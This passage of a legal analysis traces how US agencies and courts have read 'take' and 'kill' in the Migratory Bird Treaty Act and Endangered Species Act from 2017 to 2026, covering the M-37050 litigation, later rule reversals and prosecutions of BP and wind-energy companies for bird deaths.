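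In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Department of the Interior*, Judge Caproni (2020) quoted several of the answers. One concerned a landowner who demolishes a barn knowing that the owl chicks nesting inside will die. The Service said he has not violated the Act unless his purpose was to kill them. It gave the same answer about a person who lights a fire under a chimney where birds are nesting.

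Then an oil spill at Great Harbor, Massachusetts, killed 29 birds, close to the 35 whose remains the court listed in CITGO. Caproni records that the Service declined to investigate because the deaths were incidental. The spill might not have led to a prosecution under the old practice, since the Service usually warned companies and negotiated repairs before it sought charges. But an investigation could have established whether the spill was preventable, and the possibility of charges had given companies a reason to negotiate.

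M-37050 left some protections for birds in place. Akin Gump's *New Department of Interior Solicitor's Opinion Provides Relief on Incidental Take* notes that the opinion did not affect the separate statute protecting eagles. Prosecutors could still have brought the seven eagle counts against the Moon Lake power cooperative, but not the six counts under the Act. Other agencies could also still require precautions for birds as a condition of their permits.

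The Courthouse News report on the later judgment cites a stranger example from the Natural Resources Defense Council, which said that landscapers in San Diego threw dove chicks into a tree shredder and faced no liability. If that is accurate, the landscapers acted on the birds deliberately, though their aim was presumably to clear a tree. Whether M-37050 excused them depends on whether it protected everyone who had no purpose of killing birds, or only people whose conduct was not aimed at birds. That ambiguity became the first issue in court.

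### The case in New York

Three groups of plaintiffs challenged M-37050 in the federal district court in Manhattan. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the National Wildlife Federation brought one suit in May 2018, and the National Audubon Society and three other conservation groups brought another. Eight states, including New York and California, sued in September. The Act gives private parties no right to sue, so the plaintiffs relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. In July 2019 Judge Caproni denied most of the department's motion to dismiss the cases and held that M-37050 was a final decision open to challenge.

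The plaintiffs argued that M-37050 required a state of mind, the intent to take or kill birds. If it did, they would win, because the misdemeanor is a strict liability offence, as everyone agreed and the Second Circuit had held in FMC. The department replied that the opinion limited the forbidden act to conduct directed at birds but required no particular state of mind. Caproni illustrated the difference with a child who throws rocks at birds on a pond to see them fly, and kills one. The child's conduct is directed at birds, even though the child does not intend to kill any.

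Caproni thought that M-37050 and the guidance mostly supported the plaintiffs' interpretation, since the barn example depends entirely on the landowner's purpose. But she accepted the department's version for the sake of the decision, which let the department keep both strict liability and the directed-at reading. It also meant that FMC did not settle the case, because she took FMC to be a ruling only about state of mind. That is narrower than the usual view of FMC, which places the Second Circuit among the courts that read the Act more widely. However, a footnote in FMC did leave the meaning of "kill" open.

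Even the department's version proved hard to apply. Caproni includes washing nests off a bridge with a pressure hose among acts directed at birds, and later includes it among acts that M-37050 would allow. Both descriptions are defensible, because the worker aims the hose at the nest but does so to clean the bridge.

The department asked for only modest deference, under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 Supreme Court decision that gives an agency's interpretation weight according to how persuasive it is. Caproni gave M-37050 none. The opinion had abruptly reversed more than forty years of practice, the department had issued it without public comment, and she found no evidence that the Service, which had the practical experience, had contributed to it. Tompkins had not sought public comment on M-37041 either, so that objection would count against her opinion too, though the objection about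 reversing past practice would not.

### A broad word and a clear one

On the merits, Caproni relied on the word "kill", which a 1920 dictionary defined as depriving of life. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, had used it for an accident in which the head of a workman's hatchet flies off and strikes a bystander dead. She read the phrase "by any means or in any manner" to mean that the law applies however a person kills a bird. She rejected Jorjani's argument from the neighbouring verbs because courts use that method to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, and she found "kill" broad but not ambiguous.

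Jorjani had not given an example of killing a bird without taking it, but the department's lawyers did. They described a rancher who shoots protected birds and leaves them where they fall. Caproni answered that shooting a bird does bring it under human control, and that "hunt" or "pursue" would cover the rancher anyway. Jorjani had also contradicted the example in a footnote to M-37050, where he wrote that intentional killing is a form of human control.

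The judge's most doubtful step is calling the text unambiguous. The Eighth Circuit had described both "take" and "kill" as ambiguous, and another judge who started from the statute's origins in the feather trade could reasonably agree. But even an ambiguous word should add something to a statute's meaning, and the department never convincingly explained what "kill" added under its reading.

Caproni thought the Act's words were clear, so she did not need the 1998 and 2002 statutes. She cited the military regulation only to show that the Service can write exceptions.

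That was part of her answer to the fear of unlimited liability. The department warned that without M-37050 anyone who let a cat outdoors might be a criminal. Caproni replied that a law is vague when nobody can tell what fact the government must prove, and this law is clear that the government must prove somebody killed a protected bird. Proximate cause would exclude strange and improbable deaths, and a defendant with a sympathetic case could challenge his own prosecution, as the Idaho farmer Ronald Rollins had. She called M-37050 "a solution in search of a problem", noting that the government had read the Act broadly for decades while concentrating on high-risk commercial activities.

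Caproni was right about vagueness, but her other replies do not fully answer Jorjani's objection. He was worried about common, foreseeable deaths, and proximate cause excludes only unforeseeable ones. The Service could have written an exception for cats, cars and houses, but had not done so by August 2020. Cat owners therefore still depended on the restraint of officials, which Babcock had refused to accept as a limit on a criminal statute. Caproni's answer works better as a point about the role of courts. Because the Service could regulate and judges could deal with unfair prosecutions as they arose, a court had no need to rewrite the prohibition in advance.

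Caproni ruled for the plaintiffs on 11 August 2020. The department had asked her to send M-37050 back for reconsideration while leaving it in effect. She refused and vacated the opinion, cancelling its legal effect, because its conclusion was wrong, which a better explanation could not fix, and because the department had not shown that losing it would disrupt enforcement. She did not order the department to adopt any particular interpretation in its place. The Audubon plaintiffs had originally asked her to reinstate the earlier one but had dropped that request. The Service was already working on a replacement, a regulation proposed in February 2020 that contained the same reading of the Act as M-37050.

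## Rules made and unmade, 2021 to 2026

The Fish and Wildlife Service published that regulation on 7 January 2021, thirteen days before President Trump left office. Like M-37050, it excluded incidental deaths from the Act, but a regulation is harder to undo because the Service has to propose the repeal, invite public comment and publish a final decision with reasons.

### Nine months of contradiction

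The new administration set out to remove both the regulation and M-37050. In February the Service postponed the regulation until 8 March, and Interior dropped its appeal against Judge Caproni's judgment. On 8 March Robert Anderson, the Principal Deputy Solicitor, issued M-37065, which permanently withdrew M-37050. The regulation, which contained the same reading as M-37050, took effect the same day because the Service did not postpone it again. (These dates come from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.)

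The Service proposed revoking the regulation in May 2021 and published the revocation on 4 October, effective 3 December. The directed-at reading therefore stayed in Interior's regulations for almost nine months after the department's lawyers had abandoned it. Because a regulation binds the agency that issued it, a company whose tank drowned a duck that summer could reasonably have argued that the Service had no violation to investigate.

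The revocation removed the old definition without replacing it. It could not make anything a crime, because only Congress can do that. Whether the Act covers unintended deaths again depended on the Act's wording, which courts interpreted differently.

On the day it published the revocation, the Service issued a Director's Order on enforcement priorities and announced that it was considering permits for incidental deaths. Permits would have protected businesses that took reasonable precautions. But on 1 December 2023 the Service withdrew its draft rule from White House review, citing further "technical comments". Businesses still had no permit to apply for when the administration changed. In October 2024 Jared Huffman, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House that would have added the wider reading to the Act, along with permits and civil penalties. It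 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### One page in April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Department of the Interior's Acting Solicitor restored the 2017 opinion by issuing M-37085, *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025). M-37085 is about one page long and contains no argument about what "take" or "kill" means.

The Acting Solicitor gave two reasons for the change. President Trump had ordered agencies in January to suspend, revise or rescind actions that burdened energy production, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had listed M-37065 among the documents to reconsider. These reasons explain why the department wanted a different reading, but they are not evidence that the reading is correct.

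The other reason was that the previous administration had given up M-37050 before the Second Circuit could review it. The Acting Solicitor wrote that the department "is not convinced that the matter would not have benefited from further review". The complaint about the lost appeal is fair, although the government itself asked the court to dismiss the case. But it justifies seeking a new ruling, not treating the losing argument as the law in the meantime. The Acting Solicitor did not answer Caproni's reasons for vacating M-37050.

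M-37085 makes M-37050 binding on the department again, except for "actions relying on such opinion" within the jurisdiction of the federal district court for the Southern District of New York. That district covers Manhattan, the Bronx and several counties to the north, but not Brooklyn.

Exempting only one judicial district is hard to justify. If Caproni's judgment cancelled M-37050 itself, the cancellation should apply nationwide, including in Brooklyn and Denver. If it protected only the people who had sued, it should protect them wherever they are, including in California.

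The exemption also takes no account of the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Caproni, whose FMC decision binds every federal trial court in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The FMC pond was at Middleport, in the Western District of New York. Interior's officers must now regard similar bird deaths there as lawful, although the Second Circuit upheld the convictions in FMC.

The exemption's wording is ambiguous even inside the Southern District. It covers "actions relying on such opinion", so it seems to depend on what officials do, not where birds die. It is unclear whether an official in Washington who declines to investigate a spill in the Bronx has taken an action in New York. The Acting Solicitor also repealed M-37065 everywhere without telling officials in the exempt area which reading to use instead.

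The Service dropped its plans for a permit rule ten days later, on 21 April 2025. It also rescinded the Director's Order. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Incidental Take* lists both steps, along with M-37085, as its response to the energy order. The National Law Review expected the department not to enforce the Act over incidental deaths for the rest of the administration, and said another lawsuit was a distinct possibility. Holland & Hart's *Recent Protected-Wildlife Developments* (2026), a law firm's survey of the year to August 2026, includes no new rule or lawsuit on the bird Act, though it covers many developments under other wildlife statutes.

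### The wind review

On 29 July 2025 Interior announced that it would review bird deaths at wind projects in migratory flight paths and decide whether they "qualify as 'incidental' takings of birds" under the Act. The deaths are almost certainly incidental, because turbines are not meant to kill birds. Under M-37050, which Interior had restored in April, incidental deaths do not violate the Act, so the decision should make no legal difference.

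Lawyers quickly pointed out the contradiction. In Bloomberg Government's *Advocates See Trump's Move to Kill Wind as Legally Vulnerable* (2025), Travis Annatoyn, a deputy solicitor at Interior under President Biden, said the department would have to argue that wind developers can be punished for deaths it had already said the Act did not cover. Jennifer Danis of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity said that loosening the rules for fossil fuels while tightening them for wind was the essence of "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard courts use to set aside agency decisions. A spokesperson for Interior denied any "disconnect" and said the department approves energy projects case by case.

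As Annatoyn and Danis point out, a statute that mentions neither turbines nor oil tanks can't cover accidental deaths at one and exclude them in the other. Their point does not depend on their politics, though Annatoyn served the other party and Danis's institute is no ally of the administration.

Interior has a partial defence, though it does not explain why the department put its question in terms of incidental takings under the bird Act. Officials may consider harm to birds when they decide whether to approve a project on public land, whether or not the harm is a crime. The separate eagle statute also still applies to turbines, but Holland & Hart report that the Service lifted its ban on eagle permits for wind farms in January 2026, after a judge held the presidential memorandum behind the ban unlawful.

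The review also reverses the favouritism towards wind farms that Jorjani had complained of in M-37050. This partly supports his fear of selective prosecution, but it also shows that officials can still choose their targets under a narrow reading.

### Bats in a felled tree

In 2026 the administration began reading "take" in the Endangered Species Act, too, as covering only actions directed at animals. Congress defined "take" in that act with ten verbs, including "harm" and "kill". The Fish and Wildlife Service had counted some habitat destruction as harm since 1975. Its 1981 definition covered significant habitat damage that actually kills or injures wildlife, for example by preventing it from breeding or feeding.

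The Supreme Court upheld that definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). Justice Scalia dissented, and the Fifth Circuit later used his dissent in *CITGO*. He argued that the other nine verbs all fit the traditional meaning of taking an animal, and that "harm" should too, so that it covers only acts "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal". He added that Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere in the statute, by restricting what federal agencies may do to it.

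The Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service adopted this dissent when they repealed the definition of "harm". They published the repeal, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), in the Federal Register on 14 July, and it took effect on 14 September.

The agencies had to explain how they could adopt the position that lost at the Supreme Court in *Sweet Home*. The majority in that case had used *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court abolished that deference and told judges to find a statute's best meaning themselves, though it kept earlier *Chevron* decisions as precedents. The Department of the Interior (2026) presented the repeal as a consequence of *Loper Bright*. The agencies reasoned that *Sweet Home* had approved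 the old definition only as one permissible reading, so they were free to replace it with the best one. Justice O'Connor, who had voted with the majority, wrote at the time that the decision did not prevent the agency from narrowing its regulation later.

O'Connor's remark helps the agencies only up to a point, because it supports a choice to regulate less, whereas they called the old definition unlawful. They now have to persuade judges that Scalia was right, and after *Loper Bright* those judges don't have to defer to them. *Sweet Home* may not have rested on deference alone. According to Earthjustice's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration*, the majority also relied on the ordinary meaning of "harm", the statute's purpose and several signs of what Congress intended.

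The best argument against the repeal is based on Congress's creation in 1982 of permits for takings that are "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity. Twenty states and the District of Columbia argue in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2026) that if a taking had to be purposeful, there would be no incidental takings for a permit to authorise.

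The agencies answer that the permits would still have some use, because people who fish for a common species will inevitably catch some endangered fish as well. Such a catch resembles the hunter's mistake about a duck's species, because the crew did set out to catch fish. But Scalia's test requires aiming at a particular animal, and the crew did not aim at the endangered fish in the net. The example therefore works only if the agencies relax the test they have just adopted.

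On the day the repeal took effect, Brian Nesvik, the Service's director, sent staff a directive that went further. ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026) quotes its main example: "Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it", unless the logger's purpose is to kill or capture them. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), a campaign group's press release, adds the example of a ship that accidentally strikes a whale, which under the directive has not taken it. The group lists four things that staff must now look for:

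- an affirmative act;
- intentional direction at an animal;
- a direct and immediate effect;
- a particular animal, not a population or an empty habitat.

The repealed definition was controversial because it covered habitat. The directive excuses much more than habitat loss, including direct deaths such as when a ship hits a whale. Holland & Hart's *ESA "Harm" Rescission* (2026) predicted in July that the agencies' reasoning would narrow "take" well beyond habitat. Dan Ashe, who led the Service under President Obama, told the Associated Press that the directive relieves people of responsibility for "even consequences that can be easily predicted". Interior replied that killing and wounding protected wildlife remain illegal. That is accurate but doesn't address the objection, because the directive restricts what counts as a killing.

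Under the directive, even a logger who knows that logging will kill the bats has not "taken" them. The Service reached the same conclusion in its 2018 example of owl chicks in a barn.

### Consequences for the bird Act

In CITGO, Judge Jones relied partly on a contrast between the bird Act and later statutes that cover accidental harm. That contrast disappears if the administration's new reading of the Endangered Species Act is right and "harm" does not cover accidents either. The new reading does not affect her argument from the old meaning of "take", which the government now supports.

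The government's argument in court also fits the bird Act badly. The Justice Department contends that nobody commits an offence merely by harming a listed animal: "The allegation must be that he *took* one" (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*). That is reasonable for the Endangered Species Act, where "harm" and "kill" appear only inside the definition of "take", but the bird Act lists "kill" as a separate prohibition.

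The lawsuits will test the narrow reading before the Migratory Bird Treaty Act gets another hearing. Holland & Hart counted at least six lawsuits by August 2026, and the states filed theirs on 9 September. Nine conservation groups sued in Seattle in July, and on 1 October they asked to add the directive to that case, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026). On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases without a trial.

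A timber company that relies on the directive also risks being sued by private groups, which can bring suits under the Endangered Species Act even if the Service sees no violation. An oil company relying on M-37085 does not face this risk.

*Loper Bright* changes less for birds, because Caproni had already given M-37050 no deference, but it affects any future regulation that defines incidental take. Before 2024, Interior could have asked a court to defer to the January 2021 rule, and perhaps to prefer it to an earlier judicial reading, though it was doubtful how far such deference applied to a criminal prohibition. Now no administration can settle the meaning of "kill" by regulation. A permit system would be easier to defend, because the Act expressly lets the Interior Secretary permit what it otherwise forbids, and a court looking for the best meaning of the statute would find that power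 in its text.

### One tank in three cities

Suppose a company keeps three identical open oil tanks, in Houston, Denver and Manhattan. Staff have found dead ducks in each, and a net would be cheap. Another duck drowns in each tank in 2016, 2018, 2022 and 2026.

The statute is the same in all twelve cases, since Congress did not change the words "take" or "kill" in those years. Whether those words cover these ducks is disputed, so the table lists the answer of the courts with jurisdiction over each city, then Interior's position at the time.

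| City | What the courts there have held | Interior in 2016 | Interior in 2018 | Interior in 2022 | Interior in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | CITGO (2015): not a taking; "kill" undecided | Regards it as a violation, but CITGO blocks the usual charge | Will not pursue it | Regards it as a violation, but CITGO blocks the usual charge | Will not pursue it |
| Denver | Apollo Energies (2010): a crime if foreseeable, as here | May pursue it | Will not pursue it | May pursue it | Will not pursue it |
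| Manhattan | FMC (1978): the Act covers unintended deaths | May pursue it | Will not pursue it | May pursue it | Free to pursue it, but unlikely to |

Whether the courts treat unintended bird deaths as a crime depends on the city, and their positions did not change in ten years. Interior changed its position over time and, until the Manhattan exemption, made little distinction between cities. In all four years, the company in Denver was therefore doing what its appeals court considers a crime, but it had a realistic chance of being investigated in only two of them.

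The revocation of the 2021 rule mattered most in Denver and Manhattan. JD Supra's *Incidental Take of Migratory Birds* explained to businesses at the time that it might change little in the Fifth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits but would give the Service legal support in the Second and Tenth. (The Ninth is doubtful, since its main decision concerned habitat.)

A federal prosecutor in Denver could still have charged the company in 2018, though without the Service's help in gathering evidence.

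### Five years to bring a charge

The government has five years from the offence to bring a charge under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, as it does for most federal crimes. A presidential term lasts four years, so when a new president takes office, the new administration can still decide whether to prosecute any bird death from the previous term.

When the duck drowned in Denver in 2018, for example, Interior's official position was that no crime had occurred. By 2022 Interior had withdrawn that position, and the government still had until 2023 to bring a charge. The constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws would not have protected the company, because the department had changed only its opinion of the law. Likewise, the government can charge the company over the 2026 duck until 2031, two years into the next presidential term.

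The company's better defence would be that it relied on the government's own statements. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors had charged Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical under an 1899 statute with discharging waste into a river. The Army Corps of Engineers had long read that statute as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to show that the Corps had misled it.

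The Denver company could argue this strongly for 2018, when M-37050 was in force and no court had rejected it. The argument is weaker for 2026, because M-37085 itself states that a court vacated the opinion it restores, and a company that had read it could hardly claim that the question was settled. The argument fails in Manhattan, because Interior exempted that district. It also doesn't help a company that left the tank open for its own reasons and learned of the opinion afterwards.

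An AI agent that manages the company's tanks would face the same choice between sources of law. If it treated Interior's current opinion as the law, it would leave the Denver tank open in 2026, and the company could be charged at any time in the next five years. If it followed the appeals courts, it would cover the tanks in both Denver and Manhattan. Because a net costs less than the fine, trying to predict the next election would be wasteful.

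State law is another reason to buy the net. California's endangered species statute, which the states' complaint cites, protects only listed species, so it would not help a mallard. The Texas regulation that Judge Rainey quoted against CITGO is more useful. It requires operators to net or cover large oily tanks, and neither the Fifth Circuit's ruling nor M-37085 affects it. If the Houston tank is large enough, the company has to net or cover it whatever the federal Act means, provided that Texas enforces the rule.

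## How the Act was enforced after Deepwater Horizon and at wind farms

Under the wider reading of the Act, almost any driver, homeowner or cat owner could commit the offence, but prosecutors charged almost none of them. BP and three wind energy companies pleaded guilty between 2013 and 2022. The documents in those cases help explain how officials chose whom to prosecute.

### One count for a million birds

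On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and the oil spill that followed was the most expensive in US history. Researchers estimate that it killed more than a million birds, according to Truthout's *Egged On by Industry Lobbyists, Interior Dept. Weakens Bird Protections*.

In January 2013, BP pleaded guilty to eleven counts of manslaughter and one count each of obstructing Congress, violating the Clean Water Act and taking migratory birds. It agreed to pay $4 billion, including a $100 million fine under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. The next largest fine under the Act had been the $12 million Exxon paid after the Exxon Valdez spill, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013).

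The Act's maximum fine is $15,000 per count, and prosecutors brought only one count under it. They reached $100 million through the Alternative Fines Act, a general sentencing statute that allows a fine of up to twice the financial gain or loss from an offence. Relying on that statute at trial would have been risky, because BP could have argued that calculating the loss would unduly complicate sentencing, a ground the statute recognises for not applying it, or that a jury had to find the loss beyond reasonable doubt. Without that statute, the most BP could have paid in fines on all 14 counts was $8.19 million. BP instead agreed that the larger fine was lawful.

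So the $100 million was a negotiated sum. The department justified it by comparing it with earlier fines and did not say how many birds had died. If the estimate of a million is right, BP paid less than $100 per bird.

Strict liability made little difference to the result, because a statute that punished only negligence would also have covered BP's conduct. Prosecutors alleged that BP's two senior managers on the rig negligently supervised a safety test, and that this negligence was a proximate cause of the bird deaths. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, BP admitted that the two men saw clear signs of oil and gas entering the well and did not take obvious steps to prevent the blowout.

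BP pleaded guilty in New Orleans, where the Fifth Circuit's rulings are binding. If it had fought the bird charge until that court decided CITGO in 2015, it would probably have won on that charge, but it would still have owed the other $3.9 billion.

### Eagles in Converse County

Later in 2013 Duke Energy Renewables became the first company convicted under the Act for bird deaths at wind farms. The Justice Department's *Utility Company Sentenced in Wyoming for Killing Protected Birds at Wind Projects* describes the case. PacifiCorp Energy pleaded guilty in December 2014, as another department release with the same title reports. ESI Energy, a subsidiary of NextEra, pleaded guilty in April 2022, according to the department's *ESI Energy LLC, Wholly Owned Subsidiary of Nextera Energy Resources LLC*. All three companies had built wind farms in Converse County, Wyoming.

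| Company | Birds killed | Payments | Precautions required during five years' probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke (2013) | 14 golden eagles and 149 other protected birds | $1 million, including a $400,000 fine | A compliance plan costing about $600,000 a year; applications for eagle permits |
| PacifiCorp (2014) | 38 golden eagles and 336 other protected birds | $2.5 million, including a $400,000 fine | A compliance plan costing about $600,000 a year; applications for eagle permits |
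| ESI (2022) | At least 150 bald and golden eagles | $8.07 million, including a $1.86 million fine | Up to $27 million of measures to protect eagles; $29,623 for each further eagle killed or injured; permit applications for 50 sites |

Duke and PacifiCorp paid the same fine, although PacifiCorp had found more than twice as many carcasses. But PacifiCorp paid more for eagle conservation. It gave $1.9 million to a wildlife foundation for this purpose, while Duke gave the foundation $160,000 and put $340,000 towards protecting eagle habitat. Both also paid restitution to Wyoming.

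The government mainly objected to where the companies had built. A utility can insulate a power pole after an eagle dies, but according to the department, the only way to make a badly placed turbine safe was to shut it down. Careful companies therefore had to survey the birds before building and be willing to give up a site. Duke acknowledged that it had built in a way it knew would probably kill birds, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had warned it about the risk.

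ESI received more specific warnings. In March 2019 the Service told ESI that two planned Cedar Springs wind farms could kill 44 golden eagles and 23 bald eagles in their first five years, and recommended against building them. In July the Service repeated the advice and asked ESI to shut the turbines down during daylight in certain seasons if it did build. The Service wrote again in September. ESI built the farms without adopting the shutdowns or applying for an eagle permit. Seven golden eagles were found dead at one of the farms between April 2021 and January 2022.

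NextEra's president, Rebecca Kujawa, said that such collisions were unavoidable accidents and should not be crimes. In the Associated Press' *Wind energy company kills 150 eagles in US, pleads guilty* (2022), she compared them to the risk of birds hitting any building, vehicle or aeroplane. Her argument is reasonable for a turbine that is already running, but ESI could have avoided many of these deaths by building elsewhere, and it had a forecast of how many eagles would die at this site.

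The government also complained that ESI had gained an unfair advantage. Some competitors had changed their plans, obtained permits and paid to offset eagle deaths. ESI had avoided these costs while its facilities earned hundreds of millions of dollars in tax credits. This advantage may explain why two earlier convictions in the same county had not changed its behaviour. The $8 million it paid for ignoring the Service was small compared with those credits, though the required precautions added $27 million.

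### What kills most birds

The three wind companies' cases involved 687 known bird deaths in total, over roughly a decade. Windows in the United States kill about that many every 36 seconds, on the central estimate in a table that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still posts. Its annual figures, as of 2017, come with ranges and are higher for windows and turbines than those Jorjani used:

| Cause | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
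|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Building glass | 365 million | 599 million | 988 million |
| Poison | None given | 72 million | None given |
| Collisions with electrical lines | 8 million | 25.5 million | 57.3 million |
| Communication towers | None given | 6.6 million | None given |
| Electrocution | 0.9 million | 5.6 million | 11.6 million |
| Oil pits | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1 million |
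| Wind turbines on land | 140,000 | 234,000 | 328,000 |

Some of these figures are out of date. The number for windows is probably too low, because researchers base it largely on carcasses found near buildings, and many birds fly off and die later. Kornreich, Partridge and colleagues examined the records of 3,159 birds taken to wildlife rehabilitators after collisions (*Rehabilitation outcomes of bird-building collision victims in the Northeastern United States*, 2024). About 60 percent died or had to be put down. The researchers concluded that the true toll far exceeds one billion birds a year. Birds that a person can pick up are presumably worse hurt than those that fly away, so the 60 percent can't simply be applied to every survivor, but leaving out later deaths clearly makes the estimate too low.

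The number of wind turbines has also grown. *Summary of Bird Fatality Monitoring Data Contained in AWWIC* (Schauber, Butryn and Felton, 2025) used 331 monitoring studies, many of them contributed voluntarily by wind companies, and found a median of 1.9 bird deaths per megawatt a year. The country has about 161,000 megawatts of wind capacity, which implies roughly 306,000 deaths a year. *What's Killing Birds in the US* (2025), by the consultancy WEST, gives nearly the same total, 304,217, from the same data. Schauber and colleagues warn against extrapolating like this. Because a few sites have very high rates, multiplying by the median probably gives too low a total. Even if the true total were three times as high, turbines would still kill far fewer birds than power lines do.

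There is also no sign that the turbines of Duke, the first company convicted, were unusually dangerous to birds in general. At the median rate of 3.9 deaths per turbine a year, Duke's 176 turbines would have killed nearly 700 birds annually. The charges covered 163 carcasses found over about four years, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the median allows for carcasses that nobody finds.

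But death counts are a crude measure of harm. Hunters legally shoot 40 to 50 million game birds a year, WEST notes, yet duck and goose populations have grown over the past half-century. Golden eagles are scarcer, and Lewis Grove of the American Bird Conservancy told Doyle (2025), in *Wind turbines aren't the biggest threat to birds*, that turbines kill hundreds of adults annually. He said southeastern Wyoming has probably become a "population sink", a place that drains birds from a much wider area. A prosecutor who cared about eagles therefore had good reason to start in Wyoming. This does not explain why window deaths, which affect hundreds of species, led to no comparable cases.

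### What the prosecutions followed

Whether defendants had been warned explains why they were prosecuted better than the number of birds they killed. The Service had advised all three wind companies about the risk to birds before they built their wind farms. It had also asked the Moon Lake power cooperative to fix its poles, and it gave the Kansas oil operators most of a year to cover their exhaust pipes. CITGO's own staff had warned the company.

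Most of these defendants had also passed up a precaution, though not always a cheap one. Capping an exhaust pipe in Kansas cost little, but abandoning a wind farm or shutting it down for part of the year could cost millions. In the Duke and PacifiCorp cases, the government said the companies had failed to make "all reasonable efforts", a phrase that allows for cost but sets no limit on it. *USFWS Enforces MBTA Against Wind Power For Second Time*, a note by the law firm Verrill, quotes PacifiCorp's plea agreement, in which the Service described its policy as focusing on those who kill birds without adopting reasonable and effective measures.

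Several defendants had also broken other laws or been accused of doing so. BP's offences included manslaughter, and a jury had convicted CITGO under the Clean Air Act, although the Fifth Circuit later reversed the conviction. The government said ESI had also violated the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act, but it accepted a plea under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act alone, largely because ESI agreed to seek permits and had already made some efforts to reduce the deaths.

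Differences between the circuits probably also affected where ESI was charged. At least 92 of the 150 eagles in the ESI case died in California, and that state received more than $4.6 million of the restitution, but all three counts concerned wind farms in Wyoming and New Mexico. Both states are in the Tenth Circuit, which had held that the Act covers foreseeable unintended deaths. California is in the Ninth, which Tsang and Ward count among the circuits that limit the Act to purposeful acts against birds, because of its ruling about owl habitat. The Justice Department gave no reason for its choice.

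Windows lack nearly all of these features. *Bird–building collisions in the United States*, the study behind the Service's range, attributes about 56 percent of the deaths to low-rise buildings. The Service has never written to most owners of these buildings, and few of them could be shown to have killed many birds.

The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from what prosecutors said about the companies they charged. The documents do not list companies that ignored a warning and were not charged, so we cannot tell from them how likely a charge was after an ignored warning. The same two lawyers handled the Duke and PacifiCorp cases, so some of what looks like national policy may reflect the priorities of a small team.

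### Director's Order 225

In October 2021 the Service wrote its priorities down. Director's Order 225, which took effect that December, told staff that the Act prohibited incidental take but that they should pursue only some of it. The order gave priority to two kinds of case:

- deaths that result from an activity that is otherwise illegal;
- foreseeable deaths from the lawful activities of a business or public body that did not use known "beneficial practices".

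A beneficial practice was anything done to avoid or reduce incidental deaths, such as putting a net over an oil pit. The Service did not prioritize enforcement against businesses that followed the applicable practices, members of the public doing something otherwise legal, or federal agencies that had a conservation agreement with it.

The second item is close to an ordinary negligence rule, because it added the question of reasonable care that the Tenth Circuit had left out in the Apollo case. A Kansas operator who capped every opening and still killed a bird might be guilty under the court's test, but the Service would not pursue him.

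Robbins, who had wanted pure strict liability for industry, would probably have thought the order too lenient on careful companies. The order was also enforced less strictly than it was written. The owner of a glass office tower is a business, dead birds at its base are foreseeable, and screens and dimmed lights are well-known remedies, so an owner who used neither fitted the order's description of a priority case.

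The order's last section provided that it created no enforceable rights, so a company that had followed every recommended practice could still be charged and could not rely on the order to stop the case. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service rescinded the order on 12 March 2025, about a month before Interior restored the directed-at reading. During that month, Interior still officially regarded incidental killing as a crime but had withdrawn its published statement of whom it would not pursue.

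### Three ways to authorise a death

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had meant to replace this promise with regulations. In *Migratory Bird Permits; Authorizing the Incidental Take of Migratory Birds* (2021), it announced that it wanted to codify its reading of the Act "instead of relying on enforcement discretion", and described three forms of authorisation.

An *exception* would have allowed an activity without a permit. The Service considered exceptions for noncommercial activities, including most of what homeowners do, and for businesses whose practices or technology already prevented enough bird deaths.

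To get a *general permit*, a company would have registered, paid a fee and agreed to standard conditions for its industry. The permit would have taken effect at once, without staff review. The company would have reported dead birds it found during routine maintenance, but the permit would not have set a maximum number of bird deaths. The Service was considering general permits for ten activities, among them communication towers, power lines, wind and solar farms, oil pits and fishing.

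A *specific permit* would have required an individual application and included conditions written for the project. The Service wanted to keep specific permits for unusual cases, such as sites with very large numbers of migrating birds.

The Service preferred to sort projects by criteria such as equipment design, operating practices and location, and did not intend to use the number of dead birds found at each site. Companies would then have had one less reason to avoid looking for carcasses. This approach also suits a harm made up of many small contributions, because each company would have had to do something it could control, and the Service would have measured the effect on bird populations across the whole programme. A proposed conservation fee would have paid for some of that monitoring and for habitat.

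The permits would have given industry legal certainty, but they would not have prevented most bird deaths. Buildings were not among the ten activities, and the Service was considering exceptions for all unlisted activities until it could write rules for them. The exception for homeowners would have covered most cats. The listed activities that appear in the Service's table of deaths (towers, power lines, wind turbines and oil pits) account for about 1.2 percent of its estimated total. The Service abandoned the plan in April 2025.

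### The permits that exist for eagles

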